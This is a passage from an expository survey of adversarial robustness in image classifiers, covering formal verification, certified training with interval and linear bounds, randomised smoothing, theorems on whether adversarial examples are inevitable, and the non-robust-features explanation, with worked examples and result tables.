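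Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so the number of on/off combinations has 91 digits. Reluplex needed only about 1.5 million splits to prove one safety property for 41 of the networks, but this still took 110 hours, and the program ran out of time on the other four. The running time also rises steeply with the size of the change allowed. For one input, proving that no change of up to 0.01 alters the network's advice took six seconds, while proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours.

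These networks have five inputs, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. Two years later, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 internal values, and that networks of that size could be verified only if training had limited what they could learn.

A proof's reliability also depends on the program that produces it. Reluplex uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding errors mean its answers are not strictly guaranteed. Talluri reports that a later test set, SoundnessBench, revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

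### Training against a provable bound

A proof needs only an upper bound on the worst-case loss, not its exact value. If a quick calculation gives a low enough bound, the image is safe.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, argued that such an upper bound is also safer to train against than an attack. The loss an attack finds can be lower than the true worst case, so training can reduce it just by making the attack miss, which is how single-step adversarial training led to gradient masking. When an upper bound is far too high, the training loss is too high as well, so training steers the network away from parameters that make the bound loose.

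The simplest bound of this kind is interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values that each number in the network can take. Consider a tiny network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), score = h₁ − 2h₂

Suppose that a positive score gives the correct label. For the input (0.5, 0.4) the score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. With a budget of 0.1 per input, the calculation runs as follows:

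1. x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and x₁ − x₂ between −0.1 and 0.3.
3. The ReLUs leave h₁ between 0.7 and 1.1, and h₂ between 0 and 0.3.
4. The score is therefore at least 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.1.

Since 0.1 is positive, no permitted change can alter the label. The true worst score is 0.3, at the input (0.6, 0.3). The bound is lower because it combines the smallest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.6. This looseness can make a proof fail. With a budget of 0.15, the bound falls to 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2, although the true worst score is 0.1 and the network is still robust.

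Wong and Kolter used a tighter bound that keeps track of how each ReLU depends on the inputs. If the input a of a ReLU lies between a negative number ℓ and a positive number u, they replace the ReLU with three linear conditions on its output h:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ u(a − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

In the example with a budget of 0.15, the second ReLU has ℓ = −0.2 and u = 0.4, so h₂ is at most ⅔(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2). Substituting this into the score gives

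score ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (4/3)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2)

The right-hand side is smallest at (0.65, 0.25), where it equals 0.1. This proves the case that the intervals could not. The bound is exact here, but in a deep network it is usually somewhat loose.

For a whole network, these conditions form a linear program with a variable for every internal value, which takes too long to solve for each image and each wrong class. Wong and Kolter instead used the program's dual, a companion problem for which any permitted solution gives a valid bound on the original. They showed that a single backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution, which made the bound fast enough to compute during training. Their MNIST network provably misclassifies fewer than 5.8% of test digits under any change of up to 0.1 per pixel.

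Raghunathan and colleagues took a different approach for networks with one hidden layer. They used semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices, to bound the steepest slope anywhere within the budget, rather than relying on the slope at the original image, which a network can mask. Their MNIST network misclassified 4.2% of unaltered digits, and they proved that no attack with a budget of 0.1 could raise this above 35%. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang later noted, in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), that earlier bounds of this kind were loose on networks not trained with them. Their new bound gave meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without it.

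### Why the crudest bound won

Gowal and colleagues went back to plain intervals, which take about as much computation as two forward passes. Their training loss combines the ordinary loss with the loss on the worst scores the intervals allow, where the correct class gets its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. They start training with the ordinary loss alone and a perturbation budget of zero, then gradually increase the budget and the weight on the worst-case loss. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 8.5 seconds for PGD training and two minutes for a later, faster version of Wong and Kolter's method.

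The intervals are often very loose on ordinary networks, but training produces weights for which they are tight. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 brightness steps, intervals alone certified 31.6% of test images, and a much slower exact solver raised this only to 32.0%.

The table converts the error rates that Gowal and colleagues report into accuracies. The last column is for networks that were trained on PGD examples and have no proof of robustness. The ImageNet pictures are only 64 pixels wide.

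| Dataset and budget (ℓ∞) | Interval-trained: unaltered images | Interval-trained: certified | Interval-trained: under PGD | PGD-trained: under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.3% | 92.0% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 brightness steps | 70.2% | 50.0% | 54.9% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 brightness steps | 49.5% | 32.0% | 34.8% | 47.0% |
| ImageNet, 1 brightness step | 16.0% | 6.1% | 9.1% | 30.0% |

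For the interval-trained CIFAR-10 network at 8 brightness steps, the proven accuracy is less than three percentage points below the accuracy under attack, so a better proof could add very little. The proven accuracy is low because the network classifies only 49.5% of unaltered images correctly, hardly more than Mądry's network classifies correctly under attack. Mądry's network did better partly because it was much larger than any that Gowal and colleagues could certify. When they applied PGD training to a network the same size as theirs, its accuracy under their attack was only 24%, lower than that of the interval-trained network.

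Later researchers narrowed the gap slowly. In 2022 Bohang Zhang and colleagues certified 40.06% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of up to 8 brightness steps, using a network whose units compute distances. In 2024 Altstidl and colleagues reached about 42% with the help of synthetic training images. By then, the best network without a proof had reached 73.7% under AutoAttack for changes of the same size. A valid proof settles whether a defence works, but networks with such proofs have so far been much less accurate than those trained on attacks.

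### Randomised smoothing

The third route adds random noise and needs no analysis of the network's layers. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), Lecuyer and colleagues adapted differential privacy, a data-protection method that adds noise to a calculation so that changing one person's record hardly affects the distribution of results. They applied the same mathematics to pixels instead of records. With enough noise, the most likely label provably stays the same when the pixels change slightly. Cohen and colleagues credit them with the first certified classifier for ImageNet, and went on to prove the largest radius that this kind of argument can give.

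Any classifier f can serve as the starting point. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the image:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest

Suppose f gives the most likely class with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the same label for every change with an ℓ2 length below

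R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof asks how much harm a change δ can do. Adding δ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The two clouds overlap, so a class that wins 90% of the first cloud must keep a good part of the second. Nothing else about f is known, so Cohen and colleagues look for the f that would lose the most votes. A classic result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, gives the answer: a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that f, the probability of the original class after the shift is

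Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

In the example, a change of length 0.3 lowers the probability from 90% to Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or about 75%. At a length of 0.64 the probability falls to 50%, and beyond that the other class can become more likely. No other f can give a lower probability, so the guarantee holds for any network, whatever its size or complexity. These probabilities alone can't support a stronger guarantee, because for any longer change there is some f with the same probabilities for which the label changes.

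Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. Use the count to find a lower limit on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If that limit is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise abstain.

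The certificate is therefore statistical, with a chance of at most one in a thousand that it is wrong for a given image. An ordinary network handles noisy images badly, so they trained f on images with noise of the same strength. On ImageNet they obtained these results:

| ℓ2 radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
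| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A change with an ℓ2 length of 1 could shift a thousand pixel values by 8 brightness steps each. Smoothing was the only certified defence that had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. On CIFAR-10, a smoothed 110-layer network also had higher certified accuracy in ℓ2 than the best method based on bounds, at every radius compared.

### How small the guarantee is per pixel

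An ℓ2 guarantee is weak when the attacker may change every pixel a little. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If each changes by ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is ε√150,528, or about 388ε. The radius of 0.64 from the example therefore covers such changes only up to 0.64/388, which is about 0.4 brightness steps on a 255-step scale, while the usual ImageNet test allows 4 steps.

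Certifying 4 brightness steps this way requires a radius of about 6.1. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the sampling procedure can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ. The noise's standard deviation, σ, would therefore have to be at least 1.6, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms, but two results published the following year were discouraging. Kumar and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of noise distributions that are independent and identical across pixels, the largest ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. Gaussian noise already achieves that rate. Blum and colleagues proved that any noise able to guarantee ℓ∞ robustness for every base classifier must grow with √d in nearly every pixel, so it obscures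 the picture when the image is large enough. Both results apply to methods that, like smoothing, use only f's votes, and they do not rule out proofs that examine the network's weights.

Cohen and colleagues had already offered a partial reply. Large photographs tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and the noise in them averages out. Doubling the width and height of an image allows roughly twice the noise, and so twice the ℓ2 radius. But it also doubles √d, so the guarantee per pixel stays the same. Higher resolution therefore need not make smoothing worse, but this leaves open how to raise the guarantee per pixel from 0.4 brightness steps to 4.

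### Cost, accuracy and denoising

Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds on a single graphics card, and one ImageNet photograph took 110. At that speed, the 50,000 ImageNet photographs normally used for testing would have taken about two months, so Cohen and colleagues certified 500, which leaves a margin of error of about four percentage points on the 49% figure. Giving a label without a radius is much faster. With 100 noisy copies it took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12% of photographs. An attacker could make it abstain more often by altering an image so that two classes get nearly equal votes.

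The loss of clean accuracy has been easier to reduce. Much of it comes from having to classify very noisy pictures, and the theorem holds for any f, including one that first removes the noise. In 2020 Salman and colleagues placed a trained denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. In 2022 Carlini, Tramèr and others combined an existing classifier with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise step by step. Without retraining either, they certified 71% of ImageNet photographs at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with Cohen and colleagues' 49%.

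Diffusion purification cleans images in a similar way, but its supporters had relied on failed attacks as evidence, and their claims did not hold up when Kassis and colleagues corrected the tests. The smoothing certificate is based on counting votes and assumes nothing about gradients, so a better attack cannot overturn it. A better denoiser raises p_A and therefore the certified radius, but it does not change the formula or the conversion to a per-pixel guarantee.

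In use, the defender receives an image that someone may already have altered, and does not have the original. A certificate still helps, because if the label is constant within the budget around the received image, an original within that budget must have the same label, so the alteration did not change it. Wong and Kolter point out that rejecting every image without such a certificate would catch all adversarial examples within the budget, but would also reject some unaltered images. A certified label may still be wrong, because the proof shows only that small changes do not affect it. The proof also covers only the stated set of changes, so a certificate for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees nothing about a rotated photograph. Researchers separately dispute whether such a set is worth certifying.

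## The view that adversarial examples cannot be avoided

By early 2018 attackers had broken so many defences that several theorists began to ask whether a robust classifier was possible. They proved that for certain kinds of data, every classifier must have adversarial examples. If photographs are data of this kind, no defence could have worked, even with better testing or more computation.

### Concentration of measure

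The proofs rely on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. In such a space, any region with a reasonable share of the probability lies close to nearly all other points. A classifier's errors can form such a region, in which case nearly all other points lie close to an error.

The Gaussian case is the easiest to work through. Suppose each input is a list of 3,072 independent numbers, as many as in a CIFAR-10 image, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical input then has an ℓ2 length of about √3072, or 55, and two random inputs are about 78 apart. Suppose also that a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a region has probability Φ(a), the points within a distance η of it have probability at least Φ(a + η), where Φ(a) is the share of the bell curve below a. This gives:

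1. The errors have probability 1%, which is Φ(−2.33).
2. At least Φ(−2.33 + 2.33) = Φ(0), or 50%, of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error.
3. At least Φ(2.33), or 99%, lie within 4.65 of one.

A change of 2.33 is about 4% of the length of a typical input. The inequality doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so the distance stays at 2.33 as the inputs get longer. For an ImageNet photograph, which consists of 150,528 numbers, that distance is 0.6% of the typical length.

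The defender does best when the errors have a flat boundary, for example when they are all the inputs whose first number exceeds 2.33. Half of all inputs have a first number above 0, so the attacker can turn any of them into an error by raising that number by at most 2.33 and leaving the other 3,071 unchanged. If the errors still made up 1% of inputs but were scattered or gathered in a ball, at least as many inputs would be within 2.33 of an error. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises this distance only from 2.33 to 4.75.

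### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, looked for this effect in trained networks. They used artificial data with 500 dimensions, in which the two classes were the surfaces of spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. An input's distance from the centre was therefore enough to determine its class.

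They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points and found no errors when they tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then ran PGD, moving each point back to the surface of its own sphere after every step so that its true class stayed the same. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the experiment with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

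A simpler network helps to explain how a classifier can be so accurate and still have errors nearby. It squares its inputs after rotating them, and its boundary has the form

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

This network is perfect if every α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, well over half of the 500 values were outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was at most one in a hundred billion. At a random point, the values that are too high offset those that are too low, but an attacker can move the point towards directions whose values are all wrong in the same way. Gilmer and colleagues also started one network with perfect values and continued ordinary training. Adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, even though the average loss improved.

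Their theorem shows that if any classifier on this data is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. With 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, this limit is about 0.10. Doubling it would require an error rate of about one in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and all came close to the limit whenever the researchers could measure their error rate. On this dataset, a classifier can become much more robust only by making far fewer errors.

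### Theorems closer to images

Photographs do not lie evenly on a sphere, so other researchers looked for weaker assumptions. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a generator g turns a list z of d Gaussian random numbers into an image. They also assumed that g is smooth. In the simplest version, moving z by a distance of 1 changes the image by at most L. If no class makes up more than half of the data, the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

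1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2)

For η = 2L this is 83%. If we scale the images to the same average length as z, a typical image is about √d long. With L = 1, a change of 2 is then a fifth of the image's length for 100 random numbers and a fiftieth for 10,000. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that classifiers which rarely disagree are vulnerable to many of the same changes, which could explain transfer.

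Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, worked directly with pixel values between 0 and 1, so that an image is a point in a cube with n dimensions. They take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube, and write U for the highest density of that class relative to an even spread over the whole cube. A random image from the class is then misclassified, or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

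1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

If the images are spread evenly, U is 1, and a change of length 1 is enough for 99.97% of them. The guarantee weakens very fast as the images gather in a smaller region. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image varies over only half of the brightness range, U is 2³⁰⁷², a number with 925 digits, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18.4. A change of that length, spread evenly over the image, shifts every number by 85 brightness steps, while the usual test allows 8. Real photographs vary far less than the images in this example.

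The formula is no stronger for the ℓ∞ norm, which most robustness tests use, and at 8 brightness steps it gives no guarantee even with U = 1. A sharper version can help when a class takes up a very small part of the cube, but Shafahi and colleagues point out that some regions nearly match the formula, so a better proof could not strengthen it much in general.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves the most general theorem. Let α(b) be the largest share of the data that can lie more than a distance b from a region containing at least half of the data. If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b), then more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. To prove this, suppose that at least half of the inputs are more than b from every error. Then every error is more than b from a region containing at least half of the data,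 so by the definition of α(b) the error rate is at most α(b), which is a contradiction.

This result covers spheres, cubes and Gaussian distributions. It also covers data made of independent parts when the attacker may replace some parts entirely. With 3,072 parts and a 1% error rate, replacing 128 parts is enough to cause an error on at least half of all inputs.

The theorems differ in what they assume and in whether they apply to a perfect classifier:

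| Theorem | Assumption about the data | Must the classifier make errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Even spread over concentric spheres | Yes |
| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth generator with Gaussian inputs | No |
| Shafahi and colleagues | No class too dense anywhere in the cube | No |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any space with concentration of measure | Yes |

Fawzi's and Shafahi's theorems apply even to a classifier that makes no errors, because they measure the distance to another class instead of the distance to a mistake. If a small change within the data changes a perfect classifier's answer, the altered image belongs to the other class. The two classes are then close together, and a person should change their answer as well. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude that if people are robust to small changes, a very smooth generator with a great many random inputs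 can't be a correct model of natural images.

### Errors under noise

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies the Gaussian argument without assuming anything about how photographs are distributed. If Gaussian noise is added separately to many copies of one photograph, the noisy copies form a Gaussian cloud around it, so the isoperimetric inequality holds within that cloud.

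If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value is added to copies of a photograph and a network misclassifies 1% of them, at least half of the copies lie within 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.233 of a misclassified image. If the network's decision boundary near the photograph is roughly flat, the original is also about 0.233 from a misclassified image. By comparison, the noise has a length of about 39 on an ImageNet photograph. The distances that Ford and colleagues measured on trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks broadly matched this prediction.

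This helps explain why networks in the early experiments coped fairly well with random noise but failed under tiny adversarial changes. If the boundary is flat, a network with no error within a distance of 1 would have to misclassify fewer than one in 10²³ of these noisy copies, a rate too low for any test with random noise to confirm. The same formula gives the certified radius in randomised smoothing.

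Ford and colleagues recommended measuring errors under noise as a check on new defences, because masking a network's gradients doesn't reduce those errors. Their result links errors under noise to adversarial examples, but it doesn't show that adversarial examples are unavoidable, since a better network might reduce both.

### Random networks

Another group of theorems assumes almost nothing about the data. These theorems concern how far a given input must move to change the answer of a network whose weights are random, as they are before training starts.

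A random linear classifier shows how a small change to an input can change its classification. Suppose the input is a vector of 3,072 numbers with length 55, and each weight has a standard deviation of 1/55. The score is then typically about 1 in size, and the weight vector, which is also the score's gradient, has a length of about 1. Moving the input by about 1 against the gradient, or about 1/55 of its length, is therefore enough to change the sign of the score.

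A deep network could in principle avoid this if its gradient changed quickly from point to point. In 2020 Daniely and Shacham proved that random fully connected ReLU networks of fixed depth have adversarial examples at a distance of roughly ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input values, provided each layer is narrower than the one before. Later work removed the restriction on width. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, Daniely (2025) extended the result to convolutional networks, the usual design for images, but gave no method for finding the examples.

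Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that with probability at least 95% a single gradient step changes the network's answer, and that for typical inputs the step has a length of the order of ‖x‖/√d. No attack could succeed with a much smaller change in general, because the linear classifier already requires a change of that order. Their proof follows the same three steps as the example: the score is not large, the gradient is not small, and the gradient hardly changes over the distance the attack has to cover. The proof applies to networks with a fixed number of layers, limits on how much the layers widen, and smooth activation functions, so it excludes the ordinary ReLU.

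These theorems describe untrained networks, so a changed answer does not yet count as a mistake. Training picks out a tiny and unusual set of weights, and a result that holds for most weights may not hold for that set. Adversarial training searches specifically for the exceptions, and it finds better ones than ordinary training does, since some of the networks it produces withstand AutoAttack on most CIFAR-10 images. The theorems do suggest that networks are sensitive to small changes from the start, so training has to remove that sensitivity.

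### Whether real images meet the assumptions

One reply to the theorems of Gilmer and Mahloujifar is that a classifier need not make errors. The squaring network learned to classify the spheres perfectly when Gilmer and colleagues gave it unlimited training data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method, which produces a classifier that is nearly perfect on the spheres even under attack. This reply is less useful for photographs, because some have ambiguous labels and no known classifier gets every photograph right.

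A stronger reply is that real images are not spread out enough for the argument to apply. Images that gather in a few small regions are "concentrated" in the everyday sense but need not show concentration of measure. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) illustrates this with a sphere in 100 dimensions. When one class occupied a small region and the other the rest of the sphere, an attacker could fool the classifier on every point of the small class with a change of 0.1. When both classes occupied small regions, the classifier was quite robust.

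There is good evidence that natural images are like this. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that the images in a CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions out of 3,072. Shafahi and colleagues reached a similar view by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that this does not change the best robustness any classifier can reach, provided the perturbation budget grows in step with the image. CIFAR-10 images have about as many pixel values as digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, yet networks for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the variety of the images matters more than the number of dimensions.

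They also answered the objection that their theorem does not cover thin sets. An attacker can first add a little random noise, which thickens the set, and then search for an adversarial example from the noisy input. The theorem then applies in principle, but a slightly thickened set still has an enormous U, so the distance within which the theorem guarantees an adversarial example may be too large to matter.

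Researchers can test directly whether a dataset forces errors to be close to typical images by looking for a region that contains, say, 1% of the images and is as far as possible from the rest. If that region is far away, a 1% error rate does not by itself make small adversarial changes unavoidable. Gilmer and colleagues found such a region for MNIST by cutting off the digits at one end of the direction in which they vary most. The average distance from a digit to this region was 6.59, while the average distance to an error was only 1.3 for an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate.

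Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues turned this into a general method in 2019, and Prescott, Zhang and Evans improved it in 2021. Both groups found that the concentration in standard image sets was too weak to explain how easily attackers fool the best networks. The error regions they measured are hypothetical, and a real classifier need not make its errors there, so the measurements do not prove that anyone can build a robust network, but they do contradict the claim that the geometry of these datasets rules one out.

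Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, deny the remaining premise, that different classes lie close together. In CIFAR-10, the distance between the closest images with different labels is several times the largest ℓ∞ change usually allowed in an attack. A function that gives each image's label to everything near it would therefore be both accurate and robust on these images, though it might do badly on new photographs.

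Existing networks are far less robust than the proven limits allow. Fawzi and colleagues estimate that, whatever the classifier, a quarter of CIFAR-10 images must have an adversarial example within 10% of the image's length. The measured distance was 0.02% for an ordinary network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network was more robust even though it made four times as many errors on unaltered images (16.0% against 3.9%), the opposite of what happens on the spheres. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that the true limit may be much lower than 10%.

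The theorems also leave open the possibility that adversarial examples exist but are too hard to find. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, ruled this out for data made of independent parts by showing that an attacker who may replace whole parts can find the examples in a practical amount of time if the classifier has a constant error rate. Photographs do not have independent parts, but PGD still finds adversarial examples for ordinary image networks within seconds.

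The view survives in a weaker form, in which every dataset has some limit on robustness that no classifier can pass, but nobody knows where that limit lies for photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep learning theory, still treats it as an open question whether real data have enough structure to escape the argument, and suggests that a robust classifier may exist but be hard to find with current algorithms. Theorems about small trained networks support that suggestion. In 2022 Vardi and colleagues described datasets on which ordinary training produces a vulnerable two-layer network even though a robust one exists. Melamed and colleagues then studied two-layer networks trained on data in a flat, low-dimensional set. Ordinary training hardly adjusts how such a network responds to changes that move an input out of the set, so much of the sensitivity of its random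 starting weights remains. Such data can therefore make a robust classifier possible without leading ordinary training to find it.

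## The view that networks learn the wrong features

If a robust classifier for real images is possible but ordinary training does not find it, the problem may be what networks learn from their training data. Researchers have offered several versions of this explanation since 2014. They disagree about whether networks learn mistaken patterns or patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see. Better training should remove mistaken patterns, but any network trained only for accuracy will tend to learn the predictive ones.

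### Many small changes that add up

Early speculation blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks are, on the contrary, too linear. An ordinary digital image stores only 256 brightness levels per pixel value, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes too small to record. In a linear classifier, however, many tiny changes can add up, as they did in the three-input example in the first section. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction that raises the score, and the weights have an average size of m, the score shifts by

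ε · m · n

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 inputs. With an average weight magnitude of m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, an attacker can shift the score by ε · m · n, or about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and for weights of equal size they typically shift the score by only ε · m · √n, or about 0.02. The attacker's advantage is a factor of √n, so it grows with the size of the image.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build deep networks, though nonlinear overall, from nearly linear parts such as ReLUs because these make training easier. They took the success of FGSM, which treats the loss as linear, as evidence that this near-linearity makes networks vulnerable. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% wrong under FGSM at ε = 0.25.

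The formula leaves out the size of the original score. A bigger image gives the attacker more inputs to change, but it may also contain more evidence for the right class, and then the score grows along with the shift. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found the formal argument unconvincing and described classes of images on which linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. They also observed that the changes needed to fool a linear classifier for 3s and 7s look very different from those that fool GoogLeNet, a deep network for ImageNet.

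Later experiments gave more reasons to doubt the linear explanation. If the loss were linear within the budget, one step of FGSM would find the worst case, yet a network trained on FGSM examples can fail completely under PGD. Thermometer encoding, which its designers meant to break up linear behaviour, added no robustness of its own. The arithmetic still explains how imperceptible changes can have a large effect, but it doesn't explain why a network's weights match what people see so poorly.

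### A boundary at the wrong angle

Real images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible inputs. Tanay and Griffin proposed that the boundary between two classes crosses this sheet at a bad angle. Training determines where the boundary crosses, but it can cross at many angles without changing the label of any training image.

Suppose an input consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, while the second carries no information and never strays more than 0.01 from zero. A classifier that uses only the first number is perfect, and an attacker has to move an input by a distance of 1 to fool it. A classifier with the score

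x₁ + 20x₂

is also perfect on this data, because the second term never exceeds 0.2. But an attacker can now bring the input (1, 0) to the boundary with a change of length 0.05, almost all of it in x₂.

Tanay and Griffin attribute strong adversarial examples to overfitting. With very little regularisation, such as a weak penalty on large weights, a classifier tilts its decision boundary to fit quirks of its training data. With very strong regularisation, it comes close to assigning each input to the class with the nearest average, and adversarial examples are at their weakest. The linear classifiers that Szegedy's group tested in 2013 followed this pattern, but the strongest penalty also caused many more errors on ordinary digits.

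Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) conjectured in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt. The gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so without a tilt it would point along the sheet of real images. That would explain why the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more like recognisable pictures. However, tilting cannot explain all adversarial examples, because, as Salvatore and colleagues note, Stutz and others found in 2019 that they also exist within the sheet.

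### Fragile patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks are often sensitive to adversarial changes because they use patterns in images that people cannot see but that do help to predict the label. In their view, training only for accuracy does nothing to discourage a network from using these patterns.

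They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the worst permitted change:

E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

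A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can destroy or reverse the agreement.

Another example with two numbers shows why a network would rely on a feature that an attacker can reverse. Suppose x₁ averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, while x₂ averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. An attacker who can change each number by 0.2 can move the average of x₂ from 0.1 to −0.1, the average for the wrong class, while x₁ still averages 0.8. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 84% of the time. The most accurate classifier gives x₂ forty times as much weight as x₁ and is right 98.7% of the time, but a change of length 0.125 moves a typical input to its boundary. This boundary is also tilted, but here the tilt improves accuracy on new data. Ilyas and colleagues analysed data of this kind and proved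 that adversarial training makes a classifier less sensitive to such low-variance directions, even though they are useful.

To test the idea on real images, they tried to separate the two kinds of feature. They built a "robust" version of the CIFAR-10 training set as follows:

1. Adversarially train a network with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image, choose another training image at random as a starting point.
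3. Alter the starting image by gradient descent until the network's last hidden layer responds to it almost as it does to the original.
4. Give the result the original's label.

The starting image is unrelated to the label, so patterns that the robust network ignores should no longer predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1.

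| How the network learned | Unaltered test images | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training on the robust version | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training on the control version | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust version of the dataset gave real robustness without any adversarial examples, though much less than adversarial training did. Running PGD for up to 2,500 steps and trying the Carlini–Wagner loss lowered accuracy under attack by no more than two percentage points.

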